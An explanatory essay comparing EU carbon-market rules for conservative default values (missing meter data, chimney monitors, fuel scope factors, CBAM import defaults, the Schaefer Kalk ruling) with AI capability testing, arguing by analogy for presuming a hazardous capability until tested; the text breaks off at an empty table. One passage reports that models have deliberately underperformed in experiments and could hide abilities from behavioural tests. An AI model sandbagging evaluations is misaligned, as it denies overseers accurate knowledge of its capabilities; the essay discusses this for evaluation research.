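# Conservative default values for missing emissions data as a precedent for untested AI capabilities

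## Emissions accounts, AI capability tests and the gaps in both

A default value is a figure, fixed in advance by a rule, that is used when nobody supplies an accepted measurement. It is conservative when any error in it falls on the safe side. Carbon markets rely on conservative figures because firms pay according to the emissions they report, and measuring equipment sometimes fails. A power station whose gas meter breaks down must report an estimate for the unmetered days that is unlikely to be lower than its actual emissions. A comparable gap arises when a company releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model before properly testing whether it can help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. There is far less agreement on what regulators, or the companies themselves, should assume about such a model in the meantime.

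### How emissions trading works

An emissions trading system caps the total greenhouse gas that a group of installations may emit. The regulator issues allowances up to the cap, some free and some at auction. Each allowance permits the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is the amount of any greenhouse gas that has the same warming effect as one tonne of carbon dioxide. A firm with more allowances than emissions can sell the surplus, and a firm with too few must buy more. The EU launched its system in 2005, and it now covers the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. According to World Bank figures for early 2025, cited in *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (Dünnenberger, Astrera and colleagues, 2026), 80 carbon pricing instruments, including both taxes and trading systems, covered roughly 28% of the world's greenhouse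 gas emissions.

In the EU the routine repeats every year. The operator of an installation first writes a monitoring plan, which sets out the fuels and materials it will track, the instruments it will use and how accurate the measurements must be. The competent authority, the national body that later accepts the reports, must approve the plan. The operator then monitors its emissions through the calendar year, draws up a report and submits it to an accredited independent verifier. The verified report is due by 31 March. After that the operator surrenders one allowance for every tonne in the report, which takes the allowance out of circulation. An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays a penalty of 100 euros for each uncovered tonne and still owes the missing allowances.

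This cycle depends on accurate reporting. If a plant reports 10,000 tonnes too few, it saves the price of 10,000 allowances, and other firms can use those allowances to emit, so real emissions exceed the cap by the same amount. EU verifiers must therefore give reasonable assurance, meaning they test the data in detail before stating that the report is free from material error. Verification can still fail. Dünnenberger and colleagues recount that in 2022 China's environment ministry publicised four cases of false reporting that involved verification firms, one of which had advised companies to submit false coal samples.

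Installations mostly calculate their emissions and do not measure them directly. For the burning of a fossil fuel, the European Commission's *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022) gives this formula:

emissions (t CO2) = fuel quantity (t) × net calorific value (GJ/t) × emission factor (t CO2/GJ) × oxidation factor (%)

The net calorific value is the heat released per tonne of fuel, the emission factor is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of that heat, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns. For example, if a plant burns 1,000 tonnes of natural gas in a week, with round illustrative values of 48 GJ per tonne, 0.056 tonnes of CO2 per GJ and complete burning, it emits 1,000 × 48 × 0.056 = 2,688 tonnes and owes 2,688 allowances. Only the fuel quantity comes from a meter. The other three values come from laboratory analysis of samples or, at less demanding accuracy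 levels, from default values in published tables. Large installations must meet stricter accuracy levels than small ones. The strictest level for fuel quantity allows an uncertainty of ±1.5%.

The alternative is an instrument in the chimney that records the gas as it leaves. Operators may always choose this method, and they must use it for some emissions, such as nitrous oxide. The equipment is expensive to buy and maintain, so most systems reserve it for the largest or most variable sources.

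Offset credits need a different sort of accounting. An offset credit certifies that one tonne of emissions has been reduced or removed, usually by a project outside the capped sectors, such as a forest that its owners agree not to cut. Some systems let firms surrender credits in place of some of their allowances. Alberta allows this for up to 90% of a facility's obligation from 2026, while the EU has accepted no credits since its fourth trading phase began. The number of credits is the difference between the project's actual emissions and its baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without the project. The forest's owners can count the standing trees, but they can only estimate how many they would have felled without credit revenue. A broken meter interrupts a record of measurements, whereas an offset project's baseline can never be measured, however carefully the staff work.

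### How developers test for hazardous capabilities

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something hazardous. Some evaluations are question sets, for instance on laboratory methods in virology. In others, the model works as an agent, using tools and a computer to attempt tasks that an attacker would have to carry out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the purpose as finding out whether a system is approaching or surpassing a capability threshold.

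A capability threshold is a level of hazardous ability at which a law or company policy requires stronger safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) places it at the point where the capability becomes dangerous and makes the relevant threat more likely.

Developers mostly run these tests on their own models before release and publish the results in a system card or model card. They also write the policies that attach consequences to the results. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Most of the policies cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Their central promise is that the developer will apply given safeguards if a model reaches a given threshold. OpenAI's policy, for example,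 requires security controls and safeguards at its "High" level, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. At its "Critical" level, for capabilities that could create unprecedented new routes, the company halts further development until its protections meet a higher standard.

AI capability testing partly resembles the emissions cycle. It has a plan, a test and a published report, but usually no counterpart to the accredited verifier. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that external checks on whether companies follow their own policies were limited, that there were no standardised external audits, and that there was no established way to validate a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release.

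The results also need more interpretation than a meter reading. Developers cannot ethically or practically watch an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use stand-ins, such as testing whether the model can help someone pass a multiple-choice test on the synthesis of a pathogen. A model's score depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts to bring out its full ability. A model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed if it can search the literature or try twenty times.

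One success shows that a model can do a hazardous task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find the way to draw it out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is equally likely to have or lack some hazardous ability before any test, and that a model without the ability never passes. If the model fails a thorough test, which reveals the ability nine times in ten where it exists, the probability that it has the ability falls from 50% to about 9%. If it fails a careless test, which reveals the ability three times in ten, the probability falls only to about 41%. A system card might report both results with the same sentence, that the model did not show the capability.

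*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and judges current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that behavioural tests set no upper limit on ability unless the model cooperates, because a model could behave exactly as one without the ability would. The argument shows only that this is possible and doesn't estimate how often real models hold back, though Bengio and colleagues report that models have deliberately underperformed in experiments. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that policymakers read results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins, an approach similar in spirit to the emissions rules.

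*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) attributes to Righetti a view that seems to conflict with the asymmetry described above. On this view, a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is likely to be safe with respect to that risk, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a non-expert make a weapon. The two positions concern different steps of the inference: the asymmetry concerns whether a score reflects the model's ability, while Righetti's point concerns how the test relates to the real harm. If the test is easier than causing the harm, a model that cannot pass it is unlikely to be able to cause the harm. A failure is therefore reassuring to the extent that the testers tried hard to get the model to pass, and a success shows that the model can pass the test, but not that it is dangerous. Even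 a success can mislead when the test format is poor, because models sometimes use shortcuts to find the right option in multiple-choice tests.

### A failed meter and an unfinished test

If the gas-fired plant's flow meter fails on a Monday and a technician replaces it the following Monday while the plant keeps running, the plant's report will have readings for fifty-one weeks and none for the remaining one. By the time a verifier sees the report, the fuel has burned and nobody can meter it. An expert on Canadian carbon markets made the same complaint about missing data to Dünnenberger and colleagues. Such failures are ordinary. The Compliance Forum's *Working Paper on Data Gaps and Non-Conformities* (2013), written for the EU system, lists belt weighers that stop while production continues, contaminated laboratory samples, and delivery notes lost before anyone copied them.

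Suppose that a developer plans three biology tests for a new model: a question set, a laboratory-planning task with tools, and a study in which novices attempt practical work with and without the model's help. The first two finish on time. The third needs months, but a competitor has just launched a product, so the developer releases the model with the study half done. The system card reports the first two results but none from the novice study, which is the most direct test of whether the model helps a novice. Unlike the plant's operator, the developer can still finish the measurement, but people will already be using the model by then. An unfinished study is only one of several ways in which testing can fall short.

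One of three ways to treat such a gap is to count it as zero. The plant would report no emissions for the week and save 2,688 allowances. The developer, and everyone who relies on the system card, would treat the untested ability as absent. Few people would defend this for the plant, which plainly burned gas that week. It happens more easily with AI, because people read "no evidence of the capability" as "no capability", and because a new model, unlike a running power station, may really lack the ability.

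Another option is to use a best guess, the value that is most likely or right on average. If the plant usually burns about 1,000 tonnes of gas a week, its operator enters 1,000. Engineers normally fill gaps in a data series this way. The Compliance Forum describes the practice, which reads the expected value off a trend or a seasonal curve, but considers it unsuitable for emissions trading. A best guess about the AI model would draw on the two finished tests and on how its predecessors performed. It would be sensible evidence, but it would be too low about half the time.

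The remaining option is to enter a conservative value. Suppose that the plant's weekly consumption has varied between 900 and 1,100 tonnes. An operator who enters 1,100 reports 2,957 tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 2,688 and surrenders 269 more allowances than the best guess would require. *Article 66 Treatment of data gaps*, part of the EU regulation on monitoring emissions, requires the operator to replace missing data with "conservative surrogate data", meaning estimates that stand in for the missing measurements. The size of the margin above the best guess depends on what information survives, and formulas exist for the common cases. The European Commission's *Making conservative estimates for emissions in accordance with Article 70* (2013), non-binding guidance on an earlier version of the regulation, suggests aiming for an estimate that equals or exceeds the true emissions 95% of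 the time. The operator, who could have installed a second meter, pays for the excess.

The equivalent for an AI model would be a presumption of capability, a rule that treats the model as having the hazardous capability until adequate evidence shows otherwise. The developer would have to apply the safeguards that go with the threshold, as though the novice study had found that the model meaningfully helps novices. The developer could rebut the presumption by finishing the study and finding no such help.

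No established proposal applies the emissions rule to AI in this form, and it is not clear that the rule fits. The plant's other fifty-one weeks are a fair guide to the missing one, but earlier models may be a poor guide to a new one. A modest upward adjustment also suits a quantity in tonnes better than a capability threshold, which a model either reaches or does not. The question is whether, despite these differences, AI evaluation should presume that a hazardous capability is present when a developer's testing is absent, incomplete or poor at eliciting what the model can do.

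## How EU emissions trading fills a gap in monitoring data

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) contains the EU's rules for a failed meter and governs how every operator in the trading system monitors and reports emissions. The European Commission amended it five times between 2020 and 2024, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/842* (2025) corrected certain language versions. More changes may follow, since the Commission proposed significant reforms to the whole trading system in July 2026, according to the legal blog Global ELR.

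### What counts as conservative

Article 3(20) of the regulation calls an approach conservative when its assumptions are chosen to ensure that "no under-estimation of annual emissions occurs". The definition sets no upper limit on the estimate. It applies to the annual total, so the estimate for a particular hour may be too low as long as the total for the year is not. Read literally, the definition requires a guarantee that no one can give with incomplete data. Under the Commission's 2013 guidance, an estimate need only be high enough 95% of the time.

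Article 7 also requires operators to ensure that their figures are neither systematically nor knowingly inaccurate, whether too high or too low. A conservative estimate is deliberately inaccurate, so it is compatible with this requirement only as an exception. Article 5 therefore requires operators to take measures to prevent data gaps.

Some default values in the regulation have no conservative safety margin. One annex lists standard figures for common fuels, such as 48.0 GJ per tonne and 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule for natural gas. Most of these come from the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on climate. Some plants' gas will contain slightly more carbon than the listed figure and some slightly less, so the errors should largely cancel across many plants. Missing readings are different, because an operator has some influence over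 whether and when its equipment fails.

The regulation also requires operators to prove facts that would lower their bill. Biomass such as wood can count as zero emissions if it meets sustainability criteria. An operator that burns a mixed fuel may analyse it to find the biomass share, or skip the analysis and apply a default share of 0%. For certain synthetic fuels, Article 39a requires the 0% figure whenever the operator cannot determine the share. Suppose a plant emits 10,000 tonnes from a mixture of waste wood and plastics, and 40% of the carbon comes from the wood. With an analysis and proof of sustainability, the operator reports 6,000 tonnes. Without them, it reports 10,000, even though the fuel is known to contain wood.

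### The operator's duties

Article 66(1) requires operators to use conservative surrogate data but limits the estimate to "the respective time period and missing parameter". An operator whose gas meter has failed estimates only the missing gas consumption and still uses the laboratory's results for the heat and carbon content of the gas.

The estimation method must be written down. An operator without a written procedure for the gap in question must draw one up and ask the competent authority to approve the corresponding change to its monitoring plan. Once the authority has approved a method, the operator cannot switch to a more favourable one after the next breakdown without asking again.

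The annual report must then identify the fuel or emission source affected, give the reason for the gap and the date and time it started and ended, and state the emissions that the operator calculated from surrogate data. If the method is not yet in the monitoring plan, the operator must also describe it in detail and supply evidence that it does not underestimate emissions. The verifier and the authority can therefore see how many of the reported tonnes are estimates. In principle the public can too, because authorities must make the reports available under national access rules, though operators may mark some information as commercially sensitive.

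When a longer failure temporarily prevents an operator from following its approved plan, Article 23 requires it to apply the highest tier it can still achieve, a tier being one of the accuracy levels that the regulation sets for each quantity. The operator may use a conservative method outside the tiers only if it cannot achieve any of them. A plant that loses its best meter but still has an older one must therefore use the older one before turning to such a method. The operator must also promptly tell the authority why it has departed from the plan, what it is doing in the meantime, how it will fix the problem and when it expects to return to normal.

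An aircraft operator that lacks data for a flight must use the alternative method in its monitoring plan. If that method also fails, the operator may estimate the fuel burned from the distance between the airports, using a tool from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, or a similar body. The European Commission must approve these tools and the correction factors that compensate for modelling inaccuracies. An operator with gaps in more than 5% of its flights in a year must inform the authority and improve its monitoring. Small emitters may use the tools for all their flights, not only those with missing data. They made up 168 of the 393 aircraft operators in the system in 2024, according to the Commission's *Technical information* (2025), a statistical companion to its annual report on the carbon market.

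Underground CO2 storage has a different kind of gap, because an operator that discovers a leak may not know when it began. Under the regulation, the operator must assume that the leak began on the last date with no reported emissions from that source and continued at the rate measured on the first day of monitoring. If that date was 30 days before monitoring began and the first day's measurement is 5 tonnes, the operator adds 150 tonnes. The operator can shorten the period by showing, to the authority's satisfaction, that the leak cannot have started before some later date. If pressure records prove that the site was not leaking 10 days before monitoring began, the operator adds 50 tonnes instead.

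If the uncertainty of a leak measurement exceeds 7.5%, the operator must also add the excess to its result. An operator would report a leak measured at 1,000 tonnes with an uncertainty of 20% as 1,000 × (1 + 0.20 − 0.075) = 1,125 tonnes. The added margin shrinks as the measurement becomes more precise, and is zero at an uncertainty of 7.5% or below.

### Missing hours in a chimney monitor

Article 45 leaves the operator much less choice when instruments measure the gas in the chimney. The operator calculates emissions for each hour by multiplying the gas's average concentration by the flow of flue gas. An hour's data are invalid if the equipment was out of operation (broken or switched off), out of range (the gas was outside the range the equipment can measure) or out of control (running but failing its quality checks).

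Brief interruptions have no special consequence. If the instrument delivered at least 80% of its possible readings in an hour, the operator simply averages the readings it has. For an instrument that takes one reading a minute, 48 readings are enough. This is a best guess without any margin, and the error it can introduce over the other twelve minutes is small. Below 80%, the operator must find a substitute for the hour. For a concentration, equation 4 in Annex VIII gives the substitute as:

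substitute concentration = mean concentration + 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the values scatter around their mean. The operator normally calculates both figures from the whole reporting year. If special circumstances applied when the data went missing, it uses a period that reflects those circumstances. After major technical changes at the plant, it must agree on a representative period with the authority.

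Suppose a plant runs for 8,000 hours in a year. The CO2 concentration in its flue gas averages 150 grams per normal cubic metre (a cubic metre at 0 °C and standard atmospheric pressure), with a standard deviation of 15, and the flow is a steady 100,000 normal cubic metres an hour. An average hour then produces 150 × 100,000 = 15 million grams, or 15 tonnes. If the analyser fails for 40 hours, the substitute concentration is the average plus two standard deviations, 150 + 2 × 15 = 180 grams, which gives 18 tonnes an hour. The operator reports 7,960 × 15 + 40 × 18 = 120,120 tonnes, which is 120 tonnes more than if it had used the average. At 80 euros per allowance, the extra tonnes cost 9,600 euros.

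The addition is 0.1% of the year's emissions, which is the missing share of the year (0.5%) multiplied by twice the standard deviation, expressed as a share of the mean (20%). A plant with the same fault but an erratic fuel supply and a standard deviation of 30 would add 240 tonnes, so the formula adds least where the recorded data are the best guide to the missing data.

The safety of the margin depends on how strongly the missing hours are correlated. If concentrations follow a normal distribution, the true value for a single hour exceeds the substitute about 2.3% of the time. Over 40 hours that vary independently, high and low values offset each other, and the standard deviation of the total is only about 9.5 tonnes, against a margin of 120. If the hours all move together, for instance because the plant burned one unusual batch of fuel throughout, the standard deviation is 60 tonnes and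 the margin is two standard deviations. Real plants lie somewhere between. The rule therefore overstates emissions considerably in most cases, and in the worst case it leaves about the same 2.3% chance of understating them as for a single hour.

The formula can still fail when the cause of the gap is related to the missing value. Suppose the analyser in the example can register at most 200 grams and the concentration rises to 230 for a few hours. The instrument goes out of range because emissions are high, yet the formula gives 180. The clause on special circumstances could correct this if the operator has data from comparable periods. Article 46 also requires operators to calculate their annual emissions separately, usually from fuel, and compare the result with the measured total. But a shortfall lasting a few hours would barely show in a comparison of two annual totals.

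If the flow meter fails but the analyser still works, the operator must calculate the missing flow from a material or energy balance of the process, instead of adding two standard deviations. It must then validate that model against the remaining measurements over a period as long as the gap. The model presumably replaces the fixed margin because fuel use and combustion chemistry constrain gas flow quite tightly.

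The EU's substitute concentration does not rise as a gap grows, whereas US rules for power plants substitute higher percentiles of past readings for longer gaps. When a piece of equipment is out of operation for more than five consecutive days, however, an EU operator must report this to the authority without undue delay and propose measures to improve the monitoring system. The United Kingdom carried the European Commission's wording of Article 45 unchanged into its own law at the end of 2020.

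### When the authority makes the estimate

All these rules depend on the operator reporting something. Under Article 70, the competent authority must make a conservative estimate of an installation's emissions if no verified report arrives by the deadline, if the report has not passed verification, or if the verified report does not comply with the regulation. If the verifier has found errors too small to be material and the operator has not corrected them, the authority must assess them and make a conservative estimate "where appropriate".

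The authority must now make the estimate, although it knows much less about the plant and the regulation gives it no formula. The closest thing to one is the 95% target in the 2013 guidance. Suppose a cement works reported 96,000, 98,000, 100,000, 102,000 and 104,000 tonnes in successive years and then reported nothing. The mean is 100,000 tonnes and the standard deviation is about 3,200. A standard statistical bound for the sixth year, which allows for having only five years of data, is about 107,400 tonnes. An authority that entered this figure would expect it to be high enough 95% of the time. This assumes that the works carried on as before. If it had opened a second kiln, the authority would have to use production figures or fuel deliveries instead.

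Authorities have other data to compare with emissions reports. In the 2024 returns that the European Commission compiled, 23 countries reported cross-checking at least some installations' emissions reports against the data used to allocate free allowances, and 18 reported checking against other sources. These checks mainly test existing reports, but the same data could support an estimate when a report is missing.

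The Commission's statistics for 2024 contain no count of conservative estimates, so it is hard to establish how often authorities use Article 70. The closest figures are for verified reports that authorities rejected. They rejected 37, equal to about 0.4% of the system's 8,704 installations, and none came from aircraft operators. Authorities rejected 14 for non-compliance (ten in France, three in Poland and one in Lithuania) and 23 for other reasons (20 in France, two in Lithuania and one in Belgium). InfoEUROPA's *Mercado europeo del carbono en 2025* (2026) lists a newer Commission report, dated November 2026, which covers 2025.

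The 37 rejections are only a rough guide to the number of estimates. There may have been fewer estimates, because an operator may correct a rejected report before the authority needs to estimate anything, or more, because reports that never arrived are not counted as rejections. Sweden analysed 5% of installations' reports in detail and Belgium 10%, while fourteen returns, counting Northern Ireland's, put the share at 100%. Of those fourteen, only Poland's and Lithuania's show any rejections. Detailed checking evidently does not lead to many rejections by itself, and authorities may settle most problems by asking for corrections. On this evidence, authorities rarely make their own estimates, though the possibility that they will may be one reason why operators submit proper reports.

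### Fuel for roads and buildings

A second EU trading system covers fuel for road transport, buildings and some further sectors. Metering every car and boiler would be impractical, so the system regulates the companies that release fuel for consumption, which the regulation calls regulated entities. They had to report their 2024 emissions by 30 April 2025, and since 2026 a verifier has had to check the reports. A supplier usually knows how much diesel or heating oil it sold but may not know whether a given litre went into a lorry, which the system covers, or a tractor, which it does not cover in many countries.

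The regulation deals with this through the scope factor, a number between zero and one that represents the share of a fuel burned in the covered sectors. Article 75f puts it into the formula:

emissions = fuel released × unit conversion factor × scope factor × emission factor

Article 75l lets suppliers determine the share from physically separate fuel flows, chemical differences between fuels, tax markers and dyes, the verified reports of large installations that buy from them, a chain of contracts and invoices down to the final consumer, or consumption profiles that the authority has approved. If these methods are not technically feasible or would cost too much, a supplier may use a default value of 1, which treats all the fuel as though it were burned in a covered sector. Unlike the default under the two-deviation rule, this one is the highest possible value, since a share cannot exceed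 1.

Suppose a supplier sells 10,000 tonnes of gas oil. With the standard values of 43.0 GJ per tonne and 74.1 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, burning it releases about 31,860 tonnes of CO2. If the covered sectors burn 80% of the fuel, the correct figure for this system is about 25,490 tonnes. The default counts all the fuel, which adds about 6,370 tonnes. The supplier can avoid this addition by proving the 80% share with supply records.

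A default that is too high for fuel can raise costs for people outside the system, which does not happen with chimney monitors. Fuel suppliers can pass the cost on, so a farmer may pay a carbon price on diesel because the supplier could not tell farmers from hauliers. Member states may set a lower default for a certain fuel or region, but the Commission must approve it and must weigh, among other things, the cost to consumers and the risk that suppliers evade their obligations. This default may not fall below 0.95 for uses inside the covered sectors or exceed 0.05 for uses outside them. Under the equivalent of Article 70, an authority estimating the emissions of a fuel supplier that has failed to report must also consider the cost to consumers, a requirement that does not apply to factories and power stations.

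The supplier may propose a default below 1. For reporting years up to 2026, it must show the authority that the lower value is more accurate. From 2027, it must also show either that the fuel stream is very small or that the value stays within the same limits of 0.95 and 0.05. A supplier cannot choose a default merely to avoid asking its customers questions. Suppliers that rely on one had to submit a report by 31 July 2026, unless the authority set a later date, justifying why any better method is infeasible or too expensive.

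### How much measuring an authority may demand

An authority that wanted to eliminate estimates could order every operator to install better equipment. Article 18 prevents that where the cost would be unreasonable, which the regulation defines by a calculation. The authority compares the cost of the improvement, with the price of equipment spread over its economic lifetime, with a benefit computed as:

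benefit = improvement factor × 80 euros

The 80 euros is a fixed reference price per allowance. For a better fuel meter, the improvement factor is the difference between the uncertainty the operator now achieves and the uncertainty the required tier allows, multiplied by the fuel's average annual emissions over the last three years. Suppose a fuel causes 100,000 tonnes of emissions a year, the existing meter has an uncertainty of 5%, and the required tier allows 2.5%. The improvement factor is 2,500 tonnes and the benefit is 200,000 euros a year, so it is reasonable to require a new meter that costs 60,000 euros a year. For a fuel that causes 3,000 tonnes a year, the benefit is only 6,000 euros, so requiring the same meter is unreasonable.

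Some improvements, such as sending fuel samples to a laboratory instead of using default values for the fuel's properties, do not change the accuracy of the fuel quantity. For these, the regulation sets the improvement factor at 1% of average annual emissions. For a gas-fired installation emitting 20,000 tonnes a year, the benefit of the weekly analyses that natural gas requires is therefore 200 tonnes × 80 euros per tonne = 16,000 euros. If each analysis costs 250 euros, the annual cost is 13,000 euros and the authority can insist on the analyses. If each costs 400 euros, the annual cost is 20,800 euros and the operator may keep using the default value.

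The calculation somewhat favours measurement because it overstates how many tonnes an improvement would correct. An uncertainty of 5% means that about 95% of plausible values lie within 5% of the reported one, so the typical error is nearer 2%, but the calculation counts the whole 5% as tonnes at risk. Whether the result is too demanding also depends on the market, because the 80 euros stays fixed when the allowance price changes.

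The rules never treat improvements costing up to 4,000 euros in a reporting period as unreasonable, whatever the formula gives. For installations with low emissions the threshold is 1,000 euros, so small sites get some relief but are not exempt. The lower threshold applied to most installations in 2024, when 4,872 of the 8,704 counted as low emitters. The system for road and building fuels uses a reference price of 60 euros, and suppliers must include costs that fall on their customers.

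An operator whose argument is accepted may use a less accurate tier. For a major fuel or material, the largest installations may drop at most one level and others at most two. The operator must review the question in an improvement report, every two years for the largest installations and every five for the smallest, and notify the authority if a better method has become affordable. The test limits how much an operator must spend on measuring, but the operator must still report the emissions. If the cheaper meter breaks down, Article 66 applies as usual.

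### The legal limit: Schaefer Kalk

A rule can be too cautious to be lawful, as the Court of Justice of the European Union showed on 19 January 2017 in *Schaefer Kalk* (case C-460/15). The German company Schaefer Kalk makes lime by heating limestone, which releases CO2. It transferred some of this CO2 to a plant outside the trading system that makes precipitated calcium carbonate, a white mineral filler, where the gas becomes chemically bound in the solid product. The company wanted to subtract the transferred CO2 from its emissions.

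Article 49(1) of the 2012 monitoring regulation, which preceded the current one, let operators subtract transferred CO2 from their emissions only if they transferred it for underground storage. The Commission had restricted deductions to close potential loopholes, since CO2 that leaves one site can escape at another that nobody monitors. The German authority applied the rule, and the company sued. The administrative court in Berlin then asked the Court of Justice whether the rule was valid.

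The Court compared the rule with the higher-ranking directive that established the trading system. The directive defines emissions as the release of greenhouse gases into the atmosphere from sources in an installation. CO2 bound in a stable mineral is not released into the atmosphere. By counting it anyway, the regulation required operators to surrender allowances for gas that the directive did not treat as emitted. The directive allowed the Commission to write detailed monitoring rules but not to change an essential element such as the meaning of "emissions". The Court therefore declared the rule invalid in so far as it counted CO2 transferred for making precipitated calcium carbonate regardless of whether that CO2 reached the atmosphere.

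The decisive flaw in the rule was that it presumed all such gas escapes and did not let the operator prove otherwise. Other defaults in the regulation can be rebutted. The biomass share is treated as zero until the operator analyses the fuel and shows that it is sustainable, the scope factor is 1 until the supplier traces its customers, and a storage leak is assumed to have started at the last check that found no leak unless the operator proves a later start.

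The substitute for missing chimney readings is a harder case, because the operator must apply the formula whenever an hour's concentration is missing. An operator could use the Court's reasoning to object that the two extra standard deviations also charge it for gas it never emitted. The best reply is that the formula sets a figure for emissions that certainly occurred but can no longer be measured, whereas Schaefer Kalk offered to show where its gas had gone. The operator could also have avoided the formula by keeping a spare analyser.

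The judgment limits what a body with delegated powers can do through a technical rule. Such a body may choose a cautious way to measure what the parent law regulates, but it may not use caution to regulate something else. The judgment does not make every irrebuttable default unlawful. The EU legislature could have written a wider definition of emissions into the directive itself, subject to general principles such as proportionality. The current regulation has since changed to accommodate the company's kind of process. Its definition of the conversion factor, the share of a material's carbon that becomes emitted CO2, provides for CO2 that is permanently chemically bound in a product.

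## Default values for imported goods under the EU carbon border levy

The carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the greenhouse gases emitted in making certain carbon-intensive goods outside the EU. The charge is tied to the price of EU emissions allowances. CBAM is meant to prevent carbon leakage, in which production and its emissions move to countries with weaker climate policies.

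The levy applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity imported since 1 January 2026. Importers declare the emissions embedded in a year's imports and surrender one certificate for each tonne of emissions. They may first deduct any carbon price already paid abroad and an amount that reflects the free allowances EU producers still receive. Importers of no more than 50 tonnes a year of steel, aluminium, fertilisers and cement are exempt.

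*Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025), which amended the original CBAM law, lets importers declare either actual emissions, which an accredited verifier must check, or default values that the European Commission publishes. Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* explains that importers can now choose default values freely, although these were only a fallback during the trial period that ended in 2025. An EU power station with a broken meter has no such choice, but it does have a monitoring plan and good data for the rest of the year. A foreign steelworks may never have measured its emissions in a form that an EU authority would accept, so its position is closer to that of an AI developer that has run no tests at all.

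### How the Commission sets a value

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2621 gives a default value for each product from each listed country, in tables covering more than 2,400 pages. Each default starts from the country's average emission intensity for the product, in tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of goods. If that average is 2.0 for a type of steel, an importer of 100 tonnes starts from 200 tonnes of emissions, before the mark-up and deductions.

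Most of these averages come from a model built by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The model uses public data such as the International Energy Agency's energy statistics. Where its estimate for a product looked unreliable, the Commission could turn to the emissions that importers had reported during the trial period. If neither source was reliable, it averaged the ten highest emission intensities among exporting countries with good data. A country with poor statistics therefore gets a value typical of the highest emitters per unit of product. Importers use a separate table for "other countries and territories" when a country is not listed, or when its own table has no figure for the product.

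Late in the drafting, the Commission also raised some default values that were too low. According to *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*, a report by the market analysts McCloskey on the site of the metal traders' association EUROMETAL, the Commission looked at products for which it had more than 30 reported values from a country. If the 90th percentile of those values (the level that only a tenth of them exceed) was higher than the model's estimate, and the country supplied more than 3% of imports, the 90th percentile became the default. The check could only raise defaults, so a high model estimate stayed in place even if the reported values were lower.

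Some "country averages" are set at the 90th percentile of reported emissions, so they exceed most reported values even before the mark-up is added. The reported values were also unverified, so a few careless entries could raise the percentile. The Commission partly guarded against this by capping any change at 400%, according to an account by the price-reporting agency Fastmarkets in EUROMETAL's *EU Commission looks to update methodology for CBAM default values*.

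### Why the Commission adds a mark-up

A country average is too low for plants that pollute more than the average, so a mark-up is meant to cover them. It adds 10% to the default for goods imported in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. For fertilisers it is a flat 1%, according to the news service S&P Global.

The regulation's introductory recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), explain the Commission's reasoning. The Commission chose a conservative approach so that importers could not use a default to declare less than the real emissions of their goods, much as the EU's domestic rules do for missing data. It wanted the mark-up to reflect how far individual plants' emissions exceed their country's average. Because it could not easily check plant data from outside the EU, it used the spread of EU plants around the EU average.

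The spread of emissions among EU plants is a convenient substitute for the spread in other countries, but nobody knows how well it fits. EU plants have faced a carbon price since 2005, which may have pushed the dirtiest to improve or close. A country that runs old blast furnaces beside modern electric ones could easily have a wider spread. The Commission also calculated a single deviation for all EU installations, although emissions may vary much more in some industries than in others.

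The European Commission gave two reasons for raising the mark-up on default values in steps. A sudden 30% mark-up would have had a disproportionate effect on prices, and there might not be enough accredited verifiers in 2026 for every importer that wanted to declare actual emissions. According to the recitals, importers should be able to use defaults in the first years and "rely on actual emissions subsequently". S&P Global reported, after a committee of member states approved the change in December 2025, that an earlier plan had set the mark-up at 30% with no phase-in.

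The recitals give no reason for the low fertiliser rate beyond "specific considerations". A commentator quoted by S&P Global said the prospect of farmers protesting against higher costs had caught the Commission's attention. Fertilizers Europe, which represents EU producers, complained that the 1% rate would "significantly weaken" the levy. The rate gives a dirty fertiliser plant little reason to verify its emissions, since it raises a default of 2.0 only to 2.02.

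Many commentators describe the mark-up mainly as an incentive. The law firm O'Melveny says it is meant both to encourage accurate data and to account for producers with above-average emissions. Maimele (2026), in *EU's CBAM just became much tougher*, an opinion piece in a South African newspaper, argues that the rising rate makes defaults unworkable as a long-term strategy for exporters. The UK has stated the incentive openly in the rules for its own border levy, which starts in January 2027. According to SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026), the government's guiding principle is that using a default should give no advantage over determining actual emissions. In 2027 and 2028, however, the UK will use a single default value per product for all countries, with a mark-up of only 10%, again excluding fertilisers. Country-specific values will follow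 in 2029.

### Four steel plants and a rising default

Suppose the Commission puts average emissions for a steel product from one country at 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. With the mark-ups, the default is 2.2 in 2026, 2.4 in 2027 and 2.6 from 2028. Four plants in that country each send 10,000 tonnes a year to the EU, and their importers declare the lower of the default and the plant's verified emissions.

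| Plant's real emissions (t per tonne of steel) | Declared for 2026 | Declared for 2027 | Declared from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
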